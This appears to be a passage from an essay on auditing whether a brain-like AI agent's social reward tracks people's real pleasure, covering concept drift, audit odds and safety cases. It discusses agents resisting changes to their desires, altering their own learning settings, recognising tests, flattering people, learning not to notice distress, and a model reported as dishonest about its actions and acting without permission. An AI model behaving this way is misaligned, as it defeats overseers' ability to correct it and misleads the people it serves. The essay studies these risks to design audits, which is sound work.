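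Tsatsos also describes earlier work on sparse autoencoders. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly on one of Google's Gemma models. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that features of base models remained relevant in chat models but became active in different patterns, so a feature's label may need checking even when the feature survives.

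A network can also keep a representation but change how it uses it. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for the authorship of a text transferred between earlier and later versions of language models with little loss while the models were reading the text, but only partly at the position where the models formed their answers. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that further training suppresses a behaviour quickly while the underlying representation drifts slowly. An audit that repeated only the probe tests could therefore miss a change in how the agent uses its concept of pleasure.

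These experiments compare a model with a successor that has finished training, but the company's agent would never stop learning. Half a year of daily experience might change it far more or far less than one round of further training.

### Why a reader that keeps up may still go wrong

The company could retrain the probe or assessor each week on fresh labelled examples. A turn of 11 degrees is small, so weekly retraining could correct errors before they became serious. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when researchers trained language models against a probe, a frozen probe stopped working, but a continually updated one rotated and could still detect the concept.

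A reader of Byrnes's imprinting theory pointed out that the gosling's MOMMY assessor stops learning within hours of hatching while the rest of the brain goes on changing, so its accuracy should slowly decline. Byrnes thought this possible, though he noted that brains are less prone than artificial networks to overwriting what they have learned. He imagined an assessor that produced its own fresh labels. Whenever it was more than 95% confident that the gosling was looking at its mother, it would adjust itself to be completely confident. That might keep it attached to the mother as the brain's representation of her changed, or it might gradually lead it to respond to patterns in noise.

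Suppose the company's assessor trained itself like this, and each week cases of polite thanks replaced a random 2% of the cases it counted as pleasure. Each version would agree with the previous one on 98% of those cases. After 26 weeks, if none of the lost cases returned, only 59% of the cases it had accepted in March would remain. The assessor would have kept up with the world model for six months, but about two-fifths of the cases it counted as pleasure would now be polite thanks.

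The auditors should therefore run the current agent on recordings from March, for which they know how people felt. A lower score would reveal the change. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the meaning has stayed the same, because the old recordings contain none of the situations that have arisen since. The auditors also need new cases, with labels that don't come from the assessor.

### The updating dilemma

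Outside labels bring a problem that Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines a system that labels things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. Thought assessors learn from these labels to produce quick reactions, which influence what the agent wants.

If the assessors keep learning, the labels will eventually stop matching what the programmers intended. Byrnes attributes this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. New technology, for example, can create situations that the labelling system wasn't designed for. The company might label pleasure by asking people how they felt after each call, but those labels would become unreliable once people had software that filled in the answers.

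If the assessors learn for a while and then stop, bad labels can no longer affect them. But the world changes and the agent keeps learning. This causes an ontological shift, in which the concepts an assessor reads come to mean something different while its weights stay the same.

The dilemma also explains why Byrnes's pessimist doubts that pride alone can keep an agent honest indefinitely. An agent's reactions lose their meaning if it never experiences real approval or exposure, but a capable agent could keep learning from those experiences what it can get away with.

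Byrnes found both options unacceptable. He would reject a plan because of one, switch to a plan that had the other, and begin to feel that no solution existed. He now thinks this was a mistake, because people would face both problems in the long run even if nobody could build AGI.

### Too much learning and too little

An earlier essay by Byrnes, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), examines the same choice for the value function. Rewards gradually shape what the agent wants, a process Byrnes calls desire-sculpting. The longer this continues, the more closely the agent's desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. When they fit too closely, the agent is over-sculpted. For example, if people's feedback is part of the reward, such an agent might kidnap their families to make the feedback positive.

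Programmers could avoid this by stopping the process early, but an under-sculpted agent has other faults. Its desires depend on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps on the random seed. They may also lose their meaning as its concepts change, which Byrnes considers the greater danger. He also expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to avoid misleading people, in which case a single early stop would not help.

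He is therefore more interested in pausing some updates in some situations. On his account, human compassion already works this way. The assessor that recognises people learns only when a person is physically present. It still responds to thoughts of an absent friend, but her absence never trains it to stop responding, so most people don't learn that harming absent friends is fine. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of peaceful aliens he will never meet. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens' fate is immediately unpleasant.

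In 2026 Byrnes corrected the lesson he had drawn from this. He had associated paused learning with kindness, but he now thinks that pausing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. He refuses to press the button because his reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy. An auditor who freezes an assessor therefore preserves whatever attachment it has at the time. A mistaken attachment could last as long as a fear of spiders, which can survive thousands of harmless encounters in defer-to-predictor mode.

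One commenter objected that the terms "under-sculpting" and "over-sculpting" suggest a safe middle, when an agent can have both problems at once. For example, the company's agent could have a frozen assessor whose meaning had shifted and a value function that exploited every error the shift introduced.

### When the concepts themselves change

Peter de Blanc set out the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may not be well defined in the new model. The agent has to resolve this before it can plan.

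A thought assessor would keep producing output when the agent's concepts change. It multiplies its inputs by its weights, so it gives a number for any pattern in the world model, however unlike the patterns it was trained on. Suppose the agent studies psychology and replaces "she is pleased" with separate concepts for enjoyment, relief and craving. The old weights might respond to all three, or mostly to craving, in which case the agent would find it rewarding to make Zoe compulsively check her messages. This change would be unintended and would not produce an error in the log.

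Some changes of mind are less serious. Byrnes quotes Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that losing faith in God is hardly an ontological crisis, because the believer's world still contains himself, other people and matter. A world made only of microscopic particles would be far stranger. Auditors might likewise ignore most of what the agent learns and focus on changes to its concepts of people and feelings.

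*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers what an agent might do when a concept it values no longer clearly applies. Suppose programmers have made "human flourishing" desirable to the agent, and it could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Doing so would fit some associations of flourishing and conflict with others. A person would think it over, repeatedly consulting their social instincts, until they had a view. Byrnes suggests that the agent might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also build new concepts that have no value attached to them and end up indifferent.

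He thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" partly means "good". When they ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their whole moral sense, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. An agent without human-like social instincts would have nothing similar to consult.

A commenter replied that language models already reason about unfamiliar moral questions with intuitions learned from text. Byrnes agreed that today's models are basically fine, but he thought this was because they imitate people, which he expects a later kind of AI not to do. The commenter also doubted that people handle real novelty well, since modern life would fall far short of ancient Egyptian ideas about worshipping Ra. He saw no general solution except freezing both the values and the representations they depend on. The company could do that only if it accepted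 that the agent would learn nothing new about the subjects its values concern.

### Why Byrnes would mostly keep updating

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes tentatively suggests that, if programmers have to choose, they should mostly let the updates continue. People already live this way. He would also have the first such agents investigate the dangers of superintelligence and discuss their conclusions with people. This would postpone some of the upheaval that new technology brings, though he thinks rigorous philosophical thought can severely change an agent's concepts even without new technology. He also trusts a well-motivated agent to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

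This choice keeps the agent's reactions connected to real people, but the company has to keep improving its labels for as long as the agent runs and can never treat the attachment as settled. The argument from foresight is also of little help to the auditors, because an agent may protect its motive just as carefully whether it cares about Zoe's pleasure or her smiles.

Byrnes's 2025 essay discusses how an agent could avoid any experience that would change its desires, just as he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. The agent might also alter its own learning rates or build a successor with different learning code. Byrnes thinks people should assume by default that an AGI will resist changes to its desires, since an agent with different desires would abandon its current projects. He doesn't consider this inevitable, because people often welcome the ways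 their desires change with age. But an agent that had become attached to smiles could preserve that mistake by avoiding anyone whose smile might prove false.

### Learning not to notice

An agent may also avoid unhappy people because their unhappiness is unpleasant. In an invented example, it has 1,000 meetings a month. The other person is pleased in 700, each bringing a reward of 1, and displeased in 300, each bringing −1. If the agent notices everyone's feelings, its total reward is 400. If it learns to overlook half of the displeased people, the total rises to 550, although nobody is any happier. It also gets half as much practice at recognising displeasure, so its concept of displeasure may have deteriorated by the next audit.

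An agent that wants people to be happy has a reason not to make itself falsely believe that they are. Byrnes explains why in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* (2023). If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, he says, he would not persuade himself that a paper circle on his ceiling was the moon, because he would judge that plan by what he values now, and he values the real moon. A reply to this passage observes that people fail to resist this kind of self-deception all the time.

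Both of them may be right, because a desire about the world differs from a momentary displeasure. A commenter on the 2025 essay describes someone whose quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. His dislike of the smell gives him no reason not to wear a mask. If the agent only dislikes noticing Zoe's distress, it has no reason not to look away. If its rewards have also taught it to want Zoe to be well, that desire counts against looking away, and the outcome depends on whether the desire or the dislike is stronger.

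The commenter who asked Byrnes why the brain doesn't unlearn whatever leads to a painful thought had in mind someone who realises that a friend will soon be in pain. The commenter saw two ways for a learning algorithm to remove the hurt:

- It could break the link between "she feels pain" and the concept of pain. The commenter thought that continued experience of other people would normally restore the link, but that somebody who saw no human face for months, even in a picture, might lose it and become a psychopath.
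- It could stop earlier thoughts from leading to "she feels pain", perhaps by unlearning the concept of the future. The commenter supposed that useful concepts survive because they earn more reward than they cost. On that theory, a man who had learned a trade he hated should forget it once it no longer paid, yet the commenter had never heard of this happening.

Byrnes doubted that his theory makes a firm prediction about isolation, since concepts might take much longer than months to drift. He inferred that links to such concepts stay basically stable after early childhood, because adults can understand their memories from decades earlier. This is reasonable evidence that meaning can last, but it doesn't show whether the neural code stays the same or changes while the circuits that read it adapt.

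Byrnes replies that reward cannot delete what prediction has built. The lack of cases of people forgetting their trades fits this better than it fits the commenter's theory. The company could check that its code keeps reward from editing the world model, but the agent could still choose where to look. Byrnes accepts that people do this, for example by dropping a friend who is always miserable.

He finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. In *Social drives 1* he suggests that they enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, because others would admire it, and that anxiety draws their attention to the problem against their will. Love and a general drive to think about other people may also help. An agent built with only Sympathy Reward would lack these influences, so its auditors should expect it to pay less attention to suffering than people do.

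### A plan for repeating the audit

The company has to decide separately for each part of the agent whether to let it learn.

| Part of the agent | Setting | What to monitor | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detectors and reward code | Frozen | Responses to new kinds of faces, voices and avatars | The agent may overlook people who appear in new forms |
| World model | Learns continuously | The direction for "she is pleased" compared with March, and accuracy on the March recordings | None, whereas freezing it would rule out most important work |
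| Assessor for other people's pleasure | Frozen between audits, then updated with labels the auditors have checked | The reward for known cases of pleasure, and agreement with people's own reports | The agent adapts slowly to new ways of showing feelings |
| Value function | Learns, with a limit on the strength of new desires | Scores for a fixed set of plans | Possibly some learned habits |
| Attention and learning rates | Outside the agent's control | The share of displeased people it notices, and any attempt to change the settings | The agent cannot tune its own learning |

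Byrnes rules out stopping the world model from learning, because an AGI would have to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. He is less worried about limiting the value function. Planning doesn't require new desires, although learned habits do, and he thinks programmers could let the agent acquire such desires as long as those desires stayed too weak to override the important ones.

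The assessor's setting is a compromise. It can't learn from bad labels between audits, and the intervals are short enough to limit how far the underlying concepts drift. The company would still face both problems, but to a lesser degree.

If the direction for "she is pleased" drifts as in the invented example, its expected similarity to the audited direction falls below 0.9 in the sixth week. A company that chose 0.9 as its limit would have to repeat the audit about every six weeks. If each audit took two weeks and the agent stopped learning in the meantime, the agent would lose a quarter of its learning time. The auditors could instead examine a copy while the original kept learning, but when they finished, the original would have two weeks of unaudited learning.

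Certain events should bring the next audit forward:

- The agent starts to meet people through a new medium, or begins work with a population that the earlier tests left out.
- Its concept of pleasure splits, merges with another concept or becomes active in unfamiliar situations.
- Its social rewards rise, but people do not report feeling any better.
- It notices fewer displeased people, asks fewer questions about how they feel or avoids situations that might correct it.
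- It tries to change its own learning settings or to create a successor.
- The company gives it more computing power, new tools or more authority over people.

The company should also keep a complete copy of the agent from each audit. If the September audit fails, the company can return to an earlier version, but it will lose everything the agent has learned since then. The longer the gap between audits, the more learning it will lose and the more tempted it will be to explain the failure away.

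## Deciding how much confidence the checks justify

Suppose the September audit goes well. Editing the concept of Zoe's pleasure changes the reward far more than editing the concept of her smile. The agent drops the layouts she privately dislikes, and it had predicted that it would. The company now has three results suggesting that the reward is attached to her pleasure, but it can't treat them as independent evidence, because one mistake may have produced all three.

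### Three checks that agree

The auditors start with even odds between pleasure and smiles, and each check favours pleasure 5 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an agent attached to pleasure always passes a check and that an agent attached to smiles passes 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, the odds multiply:

5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1

That is a probability of about 99%. At the other extreme, a single flaw causes every wrongful pass, so an agent attached to smiles that passes one check always passes the other two. The second and third checks then add no evidence, and the odds stay at 5 to 1, or about 83%.

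Most audits would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let f be the chance that an agent attached to smiles gets through all three checks because of a shared flaw, and let r be its chance of passing any one check without that help. The chance that it passes all three is

f + (1 − f)r³

To keep each check at 5 to 1, r has to equal (0.2 − f)/(1 − f).

| Chance of a shared flaw (f) | Odds after three passes | Probability of pleasure | Highest odds from any number of such checks |
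|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 to 1 | 99.2% | No limit |
| 1% | 59 to 1 | 98.3% | 100 to 1 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 94.9% | 20 to 1 |
| 10% | 9.9 to 1 | 90.8% | 10 to 1 |
| 20% | 5 to 1 | 83.3% | 5 to 1 |

Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw cuts the odds by more than half. If the chance is 5%, three checks already bring the odds close to their limit of 20 to 1, so the auditors would learn more by looking for the flaw than by adding a fourth check of the same kind.

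Researchers also shouldn't decide by majority vote, because one failure can almost cancel two passes. Suppose an agent attached to pleasure fails a check by accident 5% of the time, while an agent attached to smiles fails it 80% of the time. Each pass then favours pleasure by 95/20, or 4.75 to 1, and each failure favours smiles by 80/5, or 16 to 1. Starting from even odds, two independent passes and one failure favour pleasure by only about 1.4 to 1.

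### Where one mistake can spoil every check

Shared labels are the most likely reason for several checks to make the same mistake. If the same raters labelled the examples for the probe, chose the recordings for the interventions and scored the behavioural tests, and they mistook a polite smile for pleasure, all three checks would repeat the error. The auditors could use different sources, such as actors' private reports for one check and people's later choices for another.

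The checks may also all be misled by the same cue. Suppose the actors can force a smile but always sound flat when they do. An agent whose reward is attached to a warm voice, rather than to pleasure, would then pass every test that separates smiles from pleasure, and editing its concept of a smile would barely affect its reward. Adding actors would help only if some of them could fake the voice too.

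A wrong idea of approval is harder to fix, because accurate labels can still describe the wrong thing. The company might want informed approval, for example, while its auditors have tested only whether the reward follows pleasure or smiles. Suppose the auditors start with equal odds on smiles, momentary pleasure and informed approval, and three independent checks together favour each of the last two over smiles by 125 to 1. The probability of smiles falls to 0.4%, and momentary pleasure and informed approval rise to 49.8% each. The auditors still can't tell whether the agent would flatter Zoe, because the checks don't distinguish momentary pleasure from informed approval.

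An agent trying to pass could also manipulate both the behavioural test and its own predictions. It would have more trouble manipulating the results of an intervention on its internal activity, so passing that check adds more confidence than another conversation would.

The auditors could estimate the overlap by training 100 small agents known to respond to smiles, then running all of them through the full audit. If 20 pass each check and the checks are independent, about one agent should pass all three. If 12 pass all three, three passes give odds of only about 8 to 1. If none does, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% under the usual sampling bound, which gives odds of roughly 33 to 1. Small agents may also be too simple to recognise a test, which would make these figures too optimistic for a large agent.

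### A safety case for a social reward

The company needs a way to set out what it is claiming and where each claim could fail. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers and argues that they should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release.

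AI companies have only begun to work this way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member then writes a dissenting report on possible flaws in the argument, and the people running the training have to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety, can each veto the run.

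OpenAI wrote these guidelines for language models. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that they apply to training but not to deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines might not be enough, but that fully implementing them would be far better than present practice.

The main claim about the company's agent might be that it can safely help one department with budgets and reports until the next audit. The table outlines the argument.

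| Supporting claim | Evidence the company could collect | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The reward code uses the inputs in its specification | Source code and logs | An input whose name misdescribes it |
| The world model has a concept of other people's pleasure | Probes that pass their controls and work in a new medium | Raters whom polite smiles fooled |
| The reward depends mainly on that concept | Removing and inserting concepts, separately and together | A concept missing from the auditors' list |
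| The agent acts on people's pleasure in its assigned work | Discordant cases in which it knows how people feel | An agent that recognises the tests |
| This will remain true until the next audit | Monitoring and an expiry date | A new medium or a new group of people |
| A mistaken attachment could do only limited damage | Restricted access, and people who can undo the agent's work | An agent that can talk its supervisors round |
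| The attachment would survive if nobody could detect the agent's lies or stop it | None at present | |

The company can make its main claim without the claim in the last row, as long as the restrictions in the row above it hold. It would need the last row's claim before giving the agent control of anything the agent could use to escape correction. No current evidence supports the last row's claim for any brain-like agent, and nobody has described a safe experiment that would.

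Byrnes wants something similar for his own proposal. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that a finished plan would have an "associated list of assumptions, and test protocols for de-risking each assumption", and extra protection against outcomes involving suffering on a vast scale. He says his ideas are very far from that.

The company's list could start with the assumption that its actors report their feelings honestly. The company could test this by letting them choose in private which layouts to keep, and comparing their choices with their reports. Another assumption is that the agent can't tell tests from ordinary work. To test this, the auditors could give a separate copy of the agent a mixture of both and reward it for sorting them correctly. If the copy does much better than chance, the fourth row of the table loses most of its support.

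OpenAI relies on the equivalent of the sixth row. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore depends heavily on isolation and security during research. It trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each new stage. The company in our example should probably do the same. Its evidence about the attachment would then be one of several layers of protection, so a mistake in that evidence would be less likely to be disastrous.

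### How exact does the attachment have to be?

Auditors might find that the reward depends 99% on pleasure and 1% on smiles. AI safety researchers disagree sharply about whether an error of this size is acceptable.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the pessimistic answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith reconstructs their argument, AIs built with current methods will acquire a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. The world such an AI would most like is worthless to people, and a superintelligence could bring that world about. The argument draws on an older idea that human values are fragile, so that extreme optimisation of even slightly wrong values destroys nearly everything people care about.

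A 1% error could do this. Suppose a powerful agent's reward is the sum of two parts, with a weight of 0.99 on pleasure and 0.01 on smiles, and the agent finds a way to manufacture a smile with a thousandth of the resources it takes to please a person. A unit of resources then yields a reward of 0.99 if used for pleasure and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 if used for smiles, so the agent will put everything into smiles. An audit in an office would not reveal this, because producing a smile there takes about as many resources as producing the pleasure behind it. Yudkowsky made the same objection to Hibbard's machine. On this view, the conditions that matter most are the ones the auditors can't test in advance.

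The result depends on the assumption that rewards add up without limit. If each part of the reward grew only with the logarithm of the amount, the same agent would spend 99% of its resources on pleasure and 1% on smiles, regardless of how many resources it took to produce a unit of each. The auditors can read the form of the reward in the code, but the learned value function may have a different form.

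Joe Carlsmith accepts that flawed long-term goals become disastrous under extreme optimisation, but he denies that developers need to build an AI with such goals. He thinks an AI would need almost perfect values to run the future without correction. He would aim instead for AIs that follow instructions safely, which he thinks depends most on a motive to reject certain actions, such as deceiving people or seizing power. That motive can be strange and imperfect as long as it produces safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the AI actually meets. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which may be reliable enough for its job even though it misclassifies specially constructed pictures that would fool no human.

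He also complains that pessimists count every case of bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. This is a fair criticism, though his examples are language models, which learn human concepts such as honesty from huge amounts of human text before anyone trains them to be honest. A brain-like agent might form those concepts later or differently.

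Carlsmith's standard gives the auditors something more specific to measure. He describes an AI's incentive to go rogue using four quantities:

- how satisfied it is with the best option that isn't rogue
- how averse it is to rogue actions in themselves
- how much it fears the consequences of failing
- how much it wants the power it could gain

An agent that got 1% of its reward from smiles might want more power than the company intended, but a strong aversion to deceiving people could still keep it safe. The company would have to test that aversion separately. Sympathy Reward probably wouldn't produce the aversion, because Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward to create a desire for outcomes, a kind of motive Carlsmith would mostly rather avoid. The aversion would have to come from Approval Reward and the pride that Byrnes hopes will grow out of it.

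Byrnes thinks such a mixture might work. His optimist suggests that the agent could see its life as a story in which it cooperates with people now and also helps bring about a good future, so that both desires fit its picture of itself. The pessimist answers that the two desires will still conflict, and that nothing guarantees which one the agent will act on. The optimist replies that he claimed only that the plan might work, which would be better than having no plan.

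A commenter on the same essay suggested that errors in the attachment would matter much less if an AI were sufficiently averse to risk, because it would then choose a small, certain gain over a gamble on seizing power, whatever its other goals. Byrnes objected that this AI would also choose the certain gain from giving advice that pleased people, even if following the advice led to disaster later. The commenter disputed his assumptions about the payoffs. Byrnes's objection is serious for a social reward because flattery is usually the safest way to get immediate approval.

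The main disagreement is whether people can keep an agent with imperfect motives out of situations where it would optimise hard for those motives. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, at least for AIs of intermediate ability that could help make the next generation safer. He reports that Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer correctable AIs as a near-term aim but expect attempts to build them to fail. Byrnes has more hope for mixed motives than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but he doubts that the intermediate period will last. He expects any brain-like AGI that can do something very important to be frighteningly close to one that could take over the world.

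They disagree less about the extremes. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down opportunities for power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives, and he wants developers to get out of that situation quickly. Almost nobody would worry about a 1% error in an agent that formats reports under supervision. The company's evidence would have to settle the cases in between, and that evidence becomes less relevant as the agent gains abilities that the tests did not cover.

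### Which results should change the decision

The odds also give the company a rough rule for when to rely on the agent. If a correct attachment would bring a benefit B and a mistaken one a harm H, relying on the agent is worthwhile on average only when

odds in favour of the correct attachment > H / B

At odds of 125 to 1, the company could accept a possible harm up to 125 times as large as the benefit. A 5% chance of a shared flaw lowers that limit to about 19 times the benefit. Help with reports might fall within the lower limit, but control over Zoe's medical treatment probably would not. An average is a poor guide to irreversible harm, so for that the company should want evidence for the last row of the safety case.

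It should write down its rules before the audit, when it doesn't yet know which results it will be tempted to excuse. Any of these should stop the project:

- The agent deceives people or alters what they see or feel in order to get a better reaction, even though it has correctly predicted that they would object.
- It behaves worse as its chance of being caught falls.
- It tries to change its own learning settings or to evade the audit.
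- The auditors can't tell small agents attached to smiles from small agents attached to pleasure when they don't know which is which.

The last result shows that a pass would mean very little, though it doesn't show that the agent is bad. New information can also reverse a decision to proceed. 卜 reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a newly discovered problem that might invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

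OpenAI applied a kind of stopping rule when it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further.

A company that trains again should keep count of the agents it has rejected. Suppose nine in a row turn out to be attached to smiles. The auditors should then no longer give the tenth even odds of being attached to pleasure. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for repeated trials, puts that chance at 1 in 11, or odds of 1 to 10. Three independent passes would raise the odds to 12.5 to 1, a tenth of the odds for a first agent that started at even odds and passed the same checks. If the checks all shared one flaw, a tenth agent that passed them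 would still be twice as likely to be attached to smiles as to pleasure.

Other results justify only narrower use. If the reward tracks pleasure in video calls but not in text, the agent can work by video. If it tracks pleasure but not informed approval, people should give the agent only tasks whose results they can check soon afterwards. If a small part of the reward depends on smiles, the agent shouldn't control cameras, filters or anything else that affects how faces look. A company can also delay its largest project while it learns from smaller ones. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

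In Byrnes's favourite plan, the first brain-like AGIs study the dangers of superintelligence and report to people. The plan is narrow in this sense because the AGIs would have read-only access to books and websites. He considers an agent that acted on its own conclusions strictly harder to make safe, because it would meet more unfamiliar situations and need a more accurate idea of what is good. He still says he hates the plan and expects it to fail. An agent that only talks could do great harm if it could persuade people of anything. He adds that using one AGI safely, for example to cure cancer, would not stop another group from building a dangerous one. This is a good reason for the company not to treat narrow use as a solution for the world, but it doesn't justify giving its own agent more freedom than the evidence supports.

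Some results should not change the decision. An agent attached to smiles is about as likely as one attached to pleasure to get good reviews from users, behave warmly in ordinary meetings and offer its own assurances. A failure is also uninformative if the agent misread Zoe's face. Before running a test, the testers can write down how often they expect each kind of agent to pass it. If the two figures are nearly the same, they should choose a different test.
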